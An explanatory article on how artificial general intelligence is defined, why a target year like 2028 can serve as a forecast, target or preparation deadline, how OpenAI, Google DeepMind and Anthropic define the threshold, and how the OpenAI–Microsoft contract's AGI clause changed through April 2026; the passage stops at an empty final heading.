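# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether to fix a single target date such as 2028

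## What AGI means and what a date for it can be used for

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a broad range of tasks, unlike a program that does one thing, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several companies have made building it their stated aim. People who use the term disagree about which tasks count, which people the machine has to match, how reliably it has to match them and when it will arrive. A person's view of when a stated level of AI will arrive is called their "timeline", and 2028 is prominent in many timelines from 2026. Whether companies, governments or researchers should organise their work around one such year depends on what the year is for, which people often don't say.

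### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997). He feared that machines able to build copies of themselves molecule by molecule would set off an arms race, and that sufficiently capable AI would have much the same effect. He used the phrase to mean AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over essentially any industrial or military job that otherwise needs a human mind, from managing a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. He thought they might arrive in the first few decades of the 21st century, and he wanted arms control in place beforehand because inspections would be much harder to obtain once a race had begun.

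Few AI researchers noticed the paper. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that the working title was "Real AI" and that, when he emailed friends for something less provocative, Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) gives a slightly different account, crediting Goertzel, Legg and a third contributor to the book, Peter Voss, with coining the term together.

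The group wanted a term to contrast with "narrow AI", meaning systems that each solve one kind of problem. "Real AI" would have implied that such systems were fake, and Goertzel conceded in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), that narrow AI is real AI too. Philosophers already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind does have one.

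The book *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) and a series of conferences from 2006 onwards spread the new term. The book distinguished the field from ordinary AI research by its focus on engineering general intelligence "in the short term", so the term came with an expectation about timing but no exact definition. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel acknowledged that it still had several closely related meanings and no precise one that researchers broadly accepted.

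### The four parts of "AGI by 2028"

Someone who says "AGI by 2028" has four things in mind: a threshold (the level of ability or effect at which a definition counts AGI as reached), a date, a probability of reaching the threshold by that date, and a purpose for naming the date. Usually only the date is explicit, but changing any of the four changes the claim.

The threshold for AGI varies widely between definitions. One definition collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, while another requires machines that could automate most of the tasks people do for pay. OpenAI's Charter requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Fletcher and Vu Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that company definitions of this sort don't specify the human standard for comparison, which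 could be the best person at each task, a person picked at random or some average of everybody.

A threshold for AGI should also include a required level of reliability. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the newest models, reports that a frontier system can work on its own for about 12 hours if it only has to succeed half the time, but for only 70 minutes if it has to succeed four times in five. Two people who accept both figures could still disagree about whether the system can do a day's work.

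Forecast dates depend on the threshold chosen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report largely drafted by language models under human direction, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The middle estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap arises because full automation also requires employers to deploy the machines. Definitions do not explain all the disagreement between forecasts, though. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

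Researchers mostly use benchmarks to check whether a system has reached a threshold. A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks make progress visible, but Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often saturate within two years of release, which means that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. Fletcher and Vu Khan point out that benchmarks mostly consist of well-specified tasks, while much of human competence lies in handling situations where goals conflict and nobody has specified the task. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can do the tasks in the test, but weaker evidence that its ability is general.

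"By 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends. A target date also needs to specify which event it refers to. A laboratory might run a qualifying system internally for months before the public can use it, and the economic effects could take years more, so people could give different years for the same system depending on which event they chose.

When people discuss a forecast, they most easily leave out the probability. Legg, who proposed the term, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% late in 2026, Inc. Russia reported. This changed his forecast even though the year stayed the same, and it still leaves about a one-in-three chance that 2028 will pass without AGI. A headline that says "DeepMind co-founder expects AGI by 2028" would fit a probability of 55% as well as one of 95%.

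### Forecasts, target dates and preparation deadlines

A date for AGI can be used as a forecast, a target or a preparation deadline. A forecast states how likely an event is by a given date, as Legg's 65% does. A target date is a date by which builders aim to have made something. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher, a system able to carry out AI research projects, by March 2028. A preparation deadline is a date by which governments, researchers or others aim to be ready. A ministry would be setting one if it resolved to rehearse its response to a large AI-run cyberattack before the end of 2027.

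A target date, a deadline and a forecast can all name the same year but succeed or fail in different ways. Builders miss a target date if they haven't built the system by then. The ministry meets its deadline if it holds the rehearsal on time, even if AGI doesn't arrive until 2040. A forecast is harder to judge, because one outcome cannot show that 65% was wrong. We need many forecasts from the same person to check whether the events they give a 65% chance happen about 65% of the time.

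An argument for one kind of date does not carry over to the others, so a forecast does not justify a target. In an essay of 30 November 2026, described by the Hungarian business site Portfolio in *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI which builds its own successor without human involvement does not exist yet but could in the near future. He concluded that developers need to slow down, and asked for laws to make them do so, rather than concluding that Anthropic ought to get there first.

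Preparing for an event can make sense even when it is unlikely. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI with a conflict over Taiwan, which they say defence planners should prepare for in detail even if they think it unlikely, because the consequences would be so large. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks AGI has a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2028 can want governments to be ready by then and still bet that it will not have arrived. That decision depends on how harmful it would be to be unready, compared with preparing too early.

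Target dates are poor evidence for forecasts, since developers may pick an ambitious date to concentrate effort while privately expecting to miss it. Targets and forecasts do influence each other, however. A confident forecast can attract money and staff and so bring AGI sooner. Sarma and colleagues call this effect reflexivity and count it among the problems with present forecasting methods.

Planners can also prepare without naming a year by using capability triggers, which are commitments that take effect when an AI reaches a stated ability. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for instance, that planners who assume AGI is far off should revise that assumption once AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own, or once they substantially automate more than half of AI research. Amodei's proposed law is similar. It would let the authorities stop a company from training or deploying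 a model above certain capability thresholds if the model lacked adequate safety guarantees. But a trigger can leave too little time to prepare. If a safeguard takes two years to build and work starts only when the ability appears, the safeguard will be two years late. Planners therefore still have to guess the date, or set the trigger well below the ability that worries them.

### How one forecast can yield several years

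A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution rather than a single year, dividing 100% among all the possible outcomes. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster has settled on a definition of AGI and writes down the following probabilities.

| AGI first arrives in | Probability | Total so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 14% | 24% |
| 2029 | 11% | 35% |
| 2030 | 8% | 43% |
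| 2031 | 6% | 49% |
| 2032 | 5% | 54% |
| 2033–2040 | 4% each year | 86% |
| 2041–2050 | 1% each year | 96% |
| After 2050, or never | 4% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. The median is the year by which arrival is 50% likely. Her running total is 49% at the end of 2031 and passes 50% during 2032, so her median is 2032. The 80% interval runs from the year the total reaches 10% (the 10th percentile) to the year it reaches 90% (the 90th percentile), which for her is 2027 to 2044.

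Her distribution is right-skewed: it has a peak near the start and a long, thin tail of later years. Forecasts of new technology tend to have this shape because the event cannot happen earlier than now, while delays have no upper limit. The tail pulls the median several years past the mode. (An average year would not help, since "never" has no date to average.)

A journalist could accurately report that she thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AGI, that she expects it around 2032, or that she thinks it could take until 2044. Readers might take these for the views of three people. The mode, 2028, is the easiest to misread, because she also thinks there is an 86% chance that AGI will not arrive in 2028 and a 76% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year.

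Which number to use again depends on the purpose. A government that plans to be ready by her median date accepts roughly even odds of being late, so the 24% probability by the end of 2028 is more useful for that decision. A builder's target date is not in the table because a target is an intention.

### Late 2026

Work done with AI in the last months of 2026 has made the argument about 2028 more pressing. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He produced it with the company's AI model Claude. The original version ran to more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. According to Inc. Russia, Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finished a series of independent technical checks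 by 27 November, and the proof passed all the main ones. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, had not yet recognised it. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) stresses that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies for work of this kind. A result like this would satisfy some definitions of AGI but would do almost nothing to meet others, such as those about paid work in general.

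Forecasters remain far apart. In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, Lee (2026) compares two predictions from the same year. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report*, published on 8 October, without defining the term. A panel of experts convened by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 2050 under a demanding definition, which requires AI to outperform top-tenth professionals at non-physical work for no more than five times the human cost. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs an investment fund and has a financial stake in the answer. He told his investors on 28 November that he expects AGI around 2027 or 2028, as Mint reported in *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* (2026).

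The recent record favours people who expected fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts, himself included, had also expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as what they promised within six months tended to take between six and eighteen. This record justifies giving a median of 2050 less weight than the reputation of its source suggests. It gives weaker support for choosing 2028, because eighteen months of progress on nearer milestones may be a poor guide to the last and hardest parts of a demanding definition. As Sarma and colleagues observe, there are also no resolved cases against which to check forecasts of AGI itself.

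## How AI companies define AGI in their own documents

Nobody can settle a forecast of AGI, partly because the companies trying to build it have published different thresholds, in documents that vary in how official they are. OpenAI's definition is in the charter that sets out its mission. Google DeepMind's are in research papers and in interviews with two of its founders, who set different thresholds. Anthropic's comes from essays on the personal website of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defines "powerful AI" instead because he dislikes the term AGI.

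### OpenAI: the Charter and what came after it

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Fletcher and Vu Khan pointed out, this leaves open which humans the system has to outperform. It also leaves open whether "most" is measured by occupations, hours or wages, and a system that passed by one measure might fail by another.

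Read literally, the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition includes roofing and nursing, so an AGI would need a robot body. In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) doubt that OpenAI meant to include physical work, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can stop working on part of a goal without redefining the goal.

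Morris and colleagues see advantages in defining AGI by economic value. The definition offers a possible way to measure AGI, and it applies however the system works inside. But some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no clear price. An AI also produces economic value only when somebody uses it, so a system that could do most jobs might still fall short of the definition if laws or wary employers kept it out of the workplace.

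In the Charter, OpenAI also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The commitment therefore depended on a forecast, and anyone applying it would have had to know what counted as success and whose probability to use. OpenAI left such specifics to case-by-case agreements.

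In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had drawn up a scale to track its progress towards AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes its five levels:

- Level 1: chatbots that hold a conversation.
- Level 2: "Reasoners", which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools to hand.
- Level 3: agents, which can take actions.
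- Level 4: AI that can help with invention.
- Level 5: AI that can do the work of an entire organisation.

Executives reportedly told staff that OpenAI was at level 1 and close to level 2. AGI is not one of the levels, and Goldman asked whether OpenAI would declare it at level 4, level 5 or beyond. The levels describe kinds of work and do not measure performance against people, so a system could help with an invention but fail at jobs that most adults can do. OpenAI could therefore report progress up the scale without deciding whether it had built AGI.

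OpenAI's chief executive published a new statement of principles on 26 April 2026. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions AGI twice and doesn't define it, while OpenAI's earlier Charter, a shorter document, mentions it twelve times. Altman also writes of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) concludes that OpenAI now cares less about AGI and more about spreading its technology widely. She also notes that the promise to step aside for another project no longer appears.

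But counting mentions is a crude way to measure a company's priorities, and six weeks later AGI was again one of OpenAI's three main goals. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) promise to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" and look ahead to a "post-AGI world", but they define neither phrase. The first makes AGI sound like a product that a company can hand out, while the second implies an event that separates one period of history from the next.

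They attach a date to the goal of an automated AI researcher. They believe that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its own researchers. We could check this without defining AGI, but someone would have to decide what fraction is significant. Altman did not withdraw the Charter's definition in either document, so the Charter is still the best guide to what OpenAI means by AGI.

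### Google DeepMind: the Levels of AGI grid

Google DeepMind's researchers have published a more detailed scheme. Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, and ignore how it works inside or whether it is conscious.
2. Require both generality (the range of tasks) and performance (how well the system does them).
3. Include cognitive tasks, and also "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but don't require physical tasks.
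4. Accept proof that the system can do the tasks, whether or not anybody has put it to work.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value.
6. Mark stages along a path to AGI instead of a single finishing line.

They then sorted AI systems into a grid whose rows are levels of performance. One column is for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined set of tasks, and the other is for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The table gives the threshold for each level, using the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary for the top two.

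| Level | Performance required |
| --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None (a calculator belongs here) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

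The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, these are adults who are literate and fluent in English, and a system at the 50th percentile writes at least as well as half of them. A system can have a high level in a narrow field. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that AlphaGo, which beat the world's leading Go player in 2016, is at level 4 in the narrow column.

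A general system has to reach the threshold on most tasks, so a "Competent AGI" could be superhuman at some and poor at others. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals at level 1, "Emerging AGI". They judged these systems competent at short essays and simple code but not at mathematics or getting facts right. That rating is now three years old, so it is of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

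The grid also has no column between narrow and general, and no percentage that defines "most" tasks. Two assessors could therefore agree on every test result but disagree about whether a system that reaches the threshold on 55% of tasks is a Competent AGI.

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate dimension that describes how people and the system work together. A system could therefore be a Competent AGI even if it only acted on a person's instructions, but OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

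Morris and colleagues also use the grid to compare other definitions. They think level 2, Competent AGI, best fits many of these, including their co-author Shane Legg's. They place OpenAI's threshold nearer to level 4, because replacing workers across the economy would require much more than matching the median skilled adult. This is their interpretation, and the Charter does not mention the 99th percentile.

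Researchers at the company later proposed a different comparison group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. The 2023 grid compares an AI that drafts contracts with people who can draft contracts, whereas the 2026 proposal would compare its reasoning with that of this broader sample, which is a lower bar for specialist work. The result would be a profile of ten scores, but Burnell and colleagues don't specify which profile would count as AGI.

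### Legg's ladder and Hassabis's stricter standard

Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, also co-authored the 2026 proposal, but he uses a simpler scale when speaking for himself. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he defined "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can manage at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He argued that a lower bar would admit systems that fail at things we expect of people, and that a much higher one would be beyond many people.

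"Full AGI" is the next level and covers everything that human minds can do, including inventing theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Artificial superintelligence, the level above that, goes far beyond human abilities. Legg has tried several times to define superintelligence exactly and has found serious problems with every attempt.

Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The AI would first attempt a large set of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and failing any of them would disqualify it. If it passed, a team with access to its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't. If they found nothing after a few months, Legg would accept that it was AGI for most practical purposes.

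Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, requires much more of AGI. Kantrowitz's January 2026 interview from Davos, *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*, quotes him defining it as a system that can exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". It would have to produce a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did. Hassabis would add physical intelligence, such as an athlete's control of the body, and considers the ability to learn "almost a defining feature" of AGI.

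The Asia Business Daily reports that in February 2026 DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI would train only on knowledge up to 1911, a few years before Einstein completed general relativity.

Kantrowitz objected that many people would call such a system superintelligent. Hassabis disagreed, because individual humans have done each of these things. But his standard covers everything humans have shown the brain can do, and no single person has met it. Legg's minimal AGI is closer to the everyday meaning of "human-level".

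Late in 2025, Altman told Kantrowitz that AGI was under-defined and that he wished everyone could agree it had already gone by and move on to superintelligence. Hassabis replied that nobody should turn AGI "into a marketing term for commercial gain". Hassabis has a commercial interest too, since a strict threshold makes it easier for Google to deny that a rival has reached AGI first. But the goal of reproducing the full range of human abilities is much older than the current competition between companies.

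The two DeepMind founders' dates differ mostly because they use "AGI" for different thresholds. In December 2025 Legg guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, while a month later Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. That puts full AGI five to eight years away, which is within Hassabis's range.

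### Anthropic: "powerful AI"

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, calls AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He prefers "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". He also dislikes the way some company leaders talk about the world after AGI, as though they were prophets leading their people to salvation. His own definition lists six properties:

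- The AI is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, mathematics and writing.
- It can use everything available to a person working remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable humans.
- It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, and asks for clarification when it needs to, like a smart employee.
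- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing power used to train it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate.

He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition requires many copies of the model, so it depends on hardware as well as on the model's ability. Someone who expects AI to become this intelligent by 2028, but also expects a shortage of chips, could reasonably give a later date for powerful AI.

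Amodei assumes the definition for the sake of the essay and accepts that others might choose differently. He needed a starting point for the five to ten years of rapid progress he goes on to describe. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated the six properties almost word for word, this time to describe the level of AI that would worry a national security adviser. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027.

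People don't always keep to the written wording in conversation. At Davos that month, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, said Amodei had predicted that a model would match Nobel laureates in many fields and do "everything a human could do". According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he defended the timing without correcting the description. His essays exclude physical work, so someone relying on this exchange would think he had predicted more than he wrote.

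Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, also suggested a replacement. Morris and colleagues report that in a 2023 book he proposed "Artificial Capable Intelligence", for AI that can complete complex, multi-step tasks in the real world. His test was to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could make $1 million within several months. Legg told the Google DeepMind podcast that a trading program might pass this test and be able to do nothing else. Suleyman published the idea before he joined Microsoft in 2024, so it is evidence of his own view and not of Microsoft's.

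### The definitions compared

| Definition | Comparison with people | Tasks that count | Autonomy needed | Ability or actual use | Who judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI (OpenAI's Charter) | "Humans", unspecified | Most economically valuable work | High | Unclear | Nobody named in the Charter |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Median adult with the skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new ones | Graded separately | Ability | Nobody named |
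| Minimal AGI (Legg) | What people can typically do | All typical cognitive tasks | Not specified | Ability | Testers who search for failures |
| Full AGI (Legg) | The most extraordinary people | The full range of human cognition | Not specified | Ability | Nobody named |
| AGI (Hassabis) | The greatest scientists, artists and athletes | All cognitive abilities, plus physical ones | Not specified | Ability | Nobody named |
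| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Nobel laureates and the most capable people | Most relevant fields, and anything done through a computer | Days or weeks of independent work | Ability, with the computing power for millions of copies | Nobody named |

Apart from OpenAI's, all these definitions clearly depend on what an AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A forecaster using one of them doesn't have to predict how quickly hospitals and law firms will adopt the technology, but a government worried about unemployment would need a separate forecast of adoption.

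### One system and six definitions

Imagine an AI that does most computer-based professional tasks as well as a professional at the 90th percentile. It drafts contracts, prepares accounts and writes software, and it can work unattended for several days. It has no body and can't learn on the job. It can follow the instructions given with each task, but after a month at an accounting firm it handles the firm's unusual clients no better than on the first day.

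This system is not minimal AGI. Legg mentioned almost exactly this weakness when he said that people starting a new job don't need to know everything when they arrive, but have to learn it over time. Failing at one thing people can typically do disqualifies an AI, however skilled it is at accounts and contracts. Its lack of a body doesn't matter to Legg. The system can't be full AGI either, since full AGI includes everything in minimal AGI. It falls even further short of Hassabis's standard, because it has no physical skills and has shown no sign of being able to invent a new theory or art form.

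The system also isn't powerful AI, though for a different reason. Amodei requires more skill than the most capable people have, and one professional in ten is still better than this system. The inability to learn over weeks might not matter. Amodei counts learning as part of intelligence, but in a footnote he accepts that an AI's learning can be temporary, lasting only while the relevant material is in front of it. If the builders raised the system to Nobel level and ran millions of copies, it might qualify as powerful AI and still fail Legg's test for minimal AGI. (One could object that nobody can finish a project lasting weeks, in the way a smart employee would, without learning along the way.)

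The system's place on the Levels of AGI grid is unclear. It is at least an Emerging AGI, but so was ChatGPT in 2023. Its professional work is at level 3, Expert. Morris and colleagues also say a general system must be able to learn new tasks, but they don't specify how long the learning has to last. If learning a new card game during one conversation is enough, the system could be an Expert AGI, provided it did as well at most cognitive tasks outside the professions. If the learning has to last beyond the conversation, the system may not be general.

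The Charter's definition also leaves it unclear whether the system counts as AGI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computer-based work accounts for 60% of all wages and that the system outperforms people at 80% of that work. It then outperforms them at 48% of all work by value, just short of "most". If computer-based work accounted for 65% of wages, the figure would be 52% and the system would qualify. It would easily qualify if OpenAI meant to count only computer-based work, but would not if "outperform humans" meant outperforming the best human at each task.

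Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's threshold two levels above Legg's, but this system might meet OpenAI's and would certainly fail to meet Legg's. Different companies' definitions can't be ranked from easiest to hardest, because each requires something that another leaves out. We therefore can't convert a date under one company's definition into a date under another's by adding a few years. If a laboratory released this system in 2028 and announced that AGI had arrived, Legg could accept all of the laboratory's measurements and still disagree.

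### What would count as proof

Company documents are good evidence of how a company says it defines AGI. If OpenAI announced AGI because it had a system that could only do mathematics, anyone could point to the Charter and object that most economically valuable work isn't mathematics. The documents are much weaker evidence of what a company would accept as proof. OpenAI's Charter specifies no test for AGI. Goldman reports that in 2024 the decision about whether AGI had been reached was up to OpenAI's board. Money depended on that decision because Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI.

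Google DeepMind's researchers have written more about measurement, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a weakness in their grid. The choice of benchmarks, the certification of results and any later revision all depend on the company that wrote it, and no formal procedure governs changes. Such a company could raise or lower the threshold when one of its own systems came close.

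Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, and they want the tasks kept private so that developers can't train their systems on the answers. This would make the scores more trustworthy, but somebody would still have to decide which scores amount to AGI, and an auditor has no special authority to do that.

Legg comes closest to describing a proof, because his two-stage test sets out what would count against a claim of AGI. Much still depends on who picks the testers and on what they think people can "typically" do. Legg was also speaking for himself, so even if a Google system passed his test, Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, could still say that AGI was years away.

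Legg told the Google DeepMind podcast that he expects AI systems, some years from now, to be so capable in so many ways that people will simply call them AGI and worry less about the definition. If the term settles this way, it will probably do so gradually, and forecasters who named a year will have no particular day to check their forecasts against.

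## Who decides that AGI has been reached: OpenAI's contract and its 2026 claim

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft, which has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, held rights under the companies' agreement that would lapse once AGI was reached. The two companies changed how they would recognise AGI and then, in April 2026, stopped tying payments to it. Four months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the AGI era had begun.

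### A licence that stopped at AGI

In July 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, says the arrangement would cancel Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI existed. Read literally, the 2019 wording is narrower and would exclude Microsoft only from AGI itself, letting it keep the older models. On either reading, Microsoft would lose access to AGI, which could be the most valuable thing OpenAI ever made.

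The Charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is a poor test for deciding when AGI has been reached. Even careful readers restate the definition in ways that change the threshold. Fortune (2025) gave it as doing most economically valuable *cognitive* tasks at least as well as a human. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), also in Fortune, gave it as doing *all* economically valuable work at least as well as humans. An AI that could do office work but no nursing might meet the 2025 version but would fail the 2026 one. With a licence at stake, each company would have had good reason to prefer the reading that suited it.

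### The $100 billion test

A later version of the agreement reportedly replaced the test based on work with one based on profits. In December 2024 The Information reported on this 2023 agreement, which the companies had not disclosed, citing documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors. According to Willison, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion.

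This makes sense as commercial protection, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI had technology that could earn enough to pay the early investors everything they were due. It makes much less sense as a test of intelligence, because a system that was exceptionally good at placing advertisements but could do nothing else might pass, while one that did brilliant research might fail if nobody could make enough money from the results.

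The figure still required judgement, because the reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits. Someone would have had to estimate a system's future earnings before it had earned them. That decision was OpenAI's alone, and Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune. Fortune adds that observers saw the power as a way for OpenAI to end or renegotiate Microsoft's rights.

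### The expert panel of October 2025

On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) set out in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*. The declaration of AGI would still come from OpenAI, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify it.

The panel addressed a conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Microsoft each had a financial stake in the decision and neither was well placed to judge it fairly. Under the same agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. The rate was 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Verification would therefore have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion of later revenue. Microsoft would have lost the same amount, though it would have recovered some of this through the value of its stake of about 27 percent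 in OpenAI.

But even a neutral panel needs a definition of AGI to apply. OpenAI's announcement did not give one, name the panel's members or explain who would choose them. In a joint statement of 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said that "the contractual definition of AGI" had not changed, but again did not publish it. If the panel had used the Charter's definition, it would have had to resolve the ambiguities itself, whereas the $100 billion test would have required more expertise in accounting than in AI.

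OpenAI also kept control over when the process began, because the panel's role was to verify a declaration and nothing in the announced terms allowed Microsoft or the panel to start the process. The panel could therefore stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but it could not act if OpenAI built AGI and didn't declare it. Not declaring it would have cost OpenAI money, since the company would have gone on sharing its revenue.

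The companies also limited the consequences of a wrong decision about AGI. Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any made after AGI, subject to safety guardrails. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first, so a dispute over AGI could affect those rights only until then.

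### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 the companies amended the agreement again. In *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The table compares the announced terms.

| Right or payment | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
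| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property | Until AGI | No longer exclusive |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as the only route to OpenAI's programming interface | Until AGI | OpenAI may sell through any cloud |
| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032 |
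| Microsoft's use of OpenAI's research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not in the announcement |

The term AGI does not appear in the April announcement. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft, concluded that the clause was gone. Brockman's remarks in September support this conclusion, although OpenAI has not published the contract.

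After trying a profit figure and then a panel, the companies chose a calendar date and a cap. No experts are needed to interpret a date in 2030, and either company can calculate what it will pay or receive. This made the definition of AGI irrelevant to the payments, so the companies could reach an agreement without improving the Charter's wording.

The amendment probably had other causes besides that problem. OpenAI's stated reasons were simplicity, flexibility and predictability, and the companies were also at odds over cloud computing. Directions on Microsoft reports that OpenAI had arranged to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's AI chips and that Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action. The companies would probably have had to renegotiate Azure's exclusivity even if they had agreed on what AGI meant.

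### "Welcome to the AGI era"

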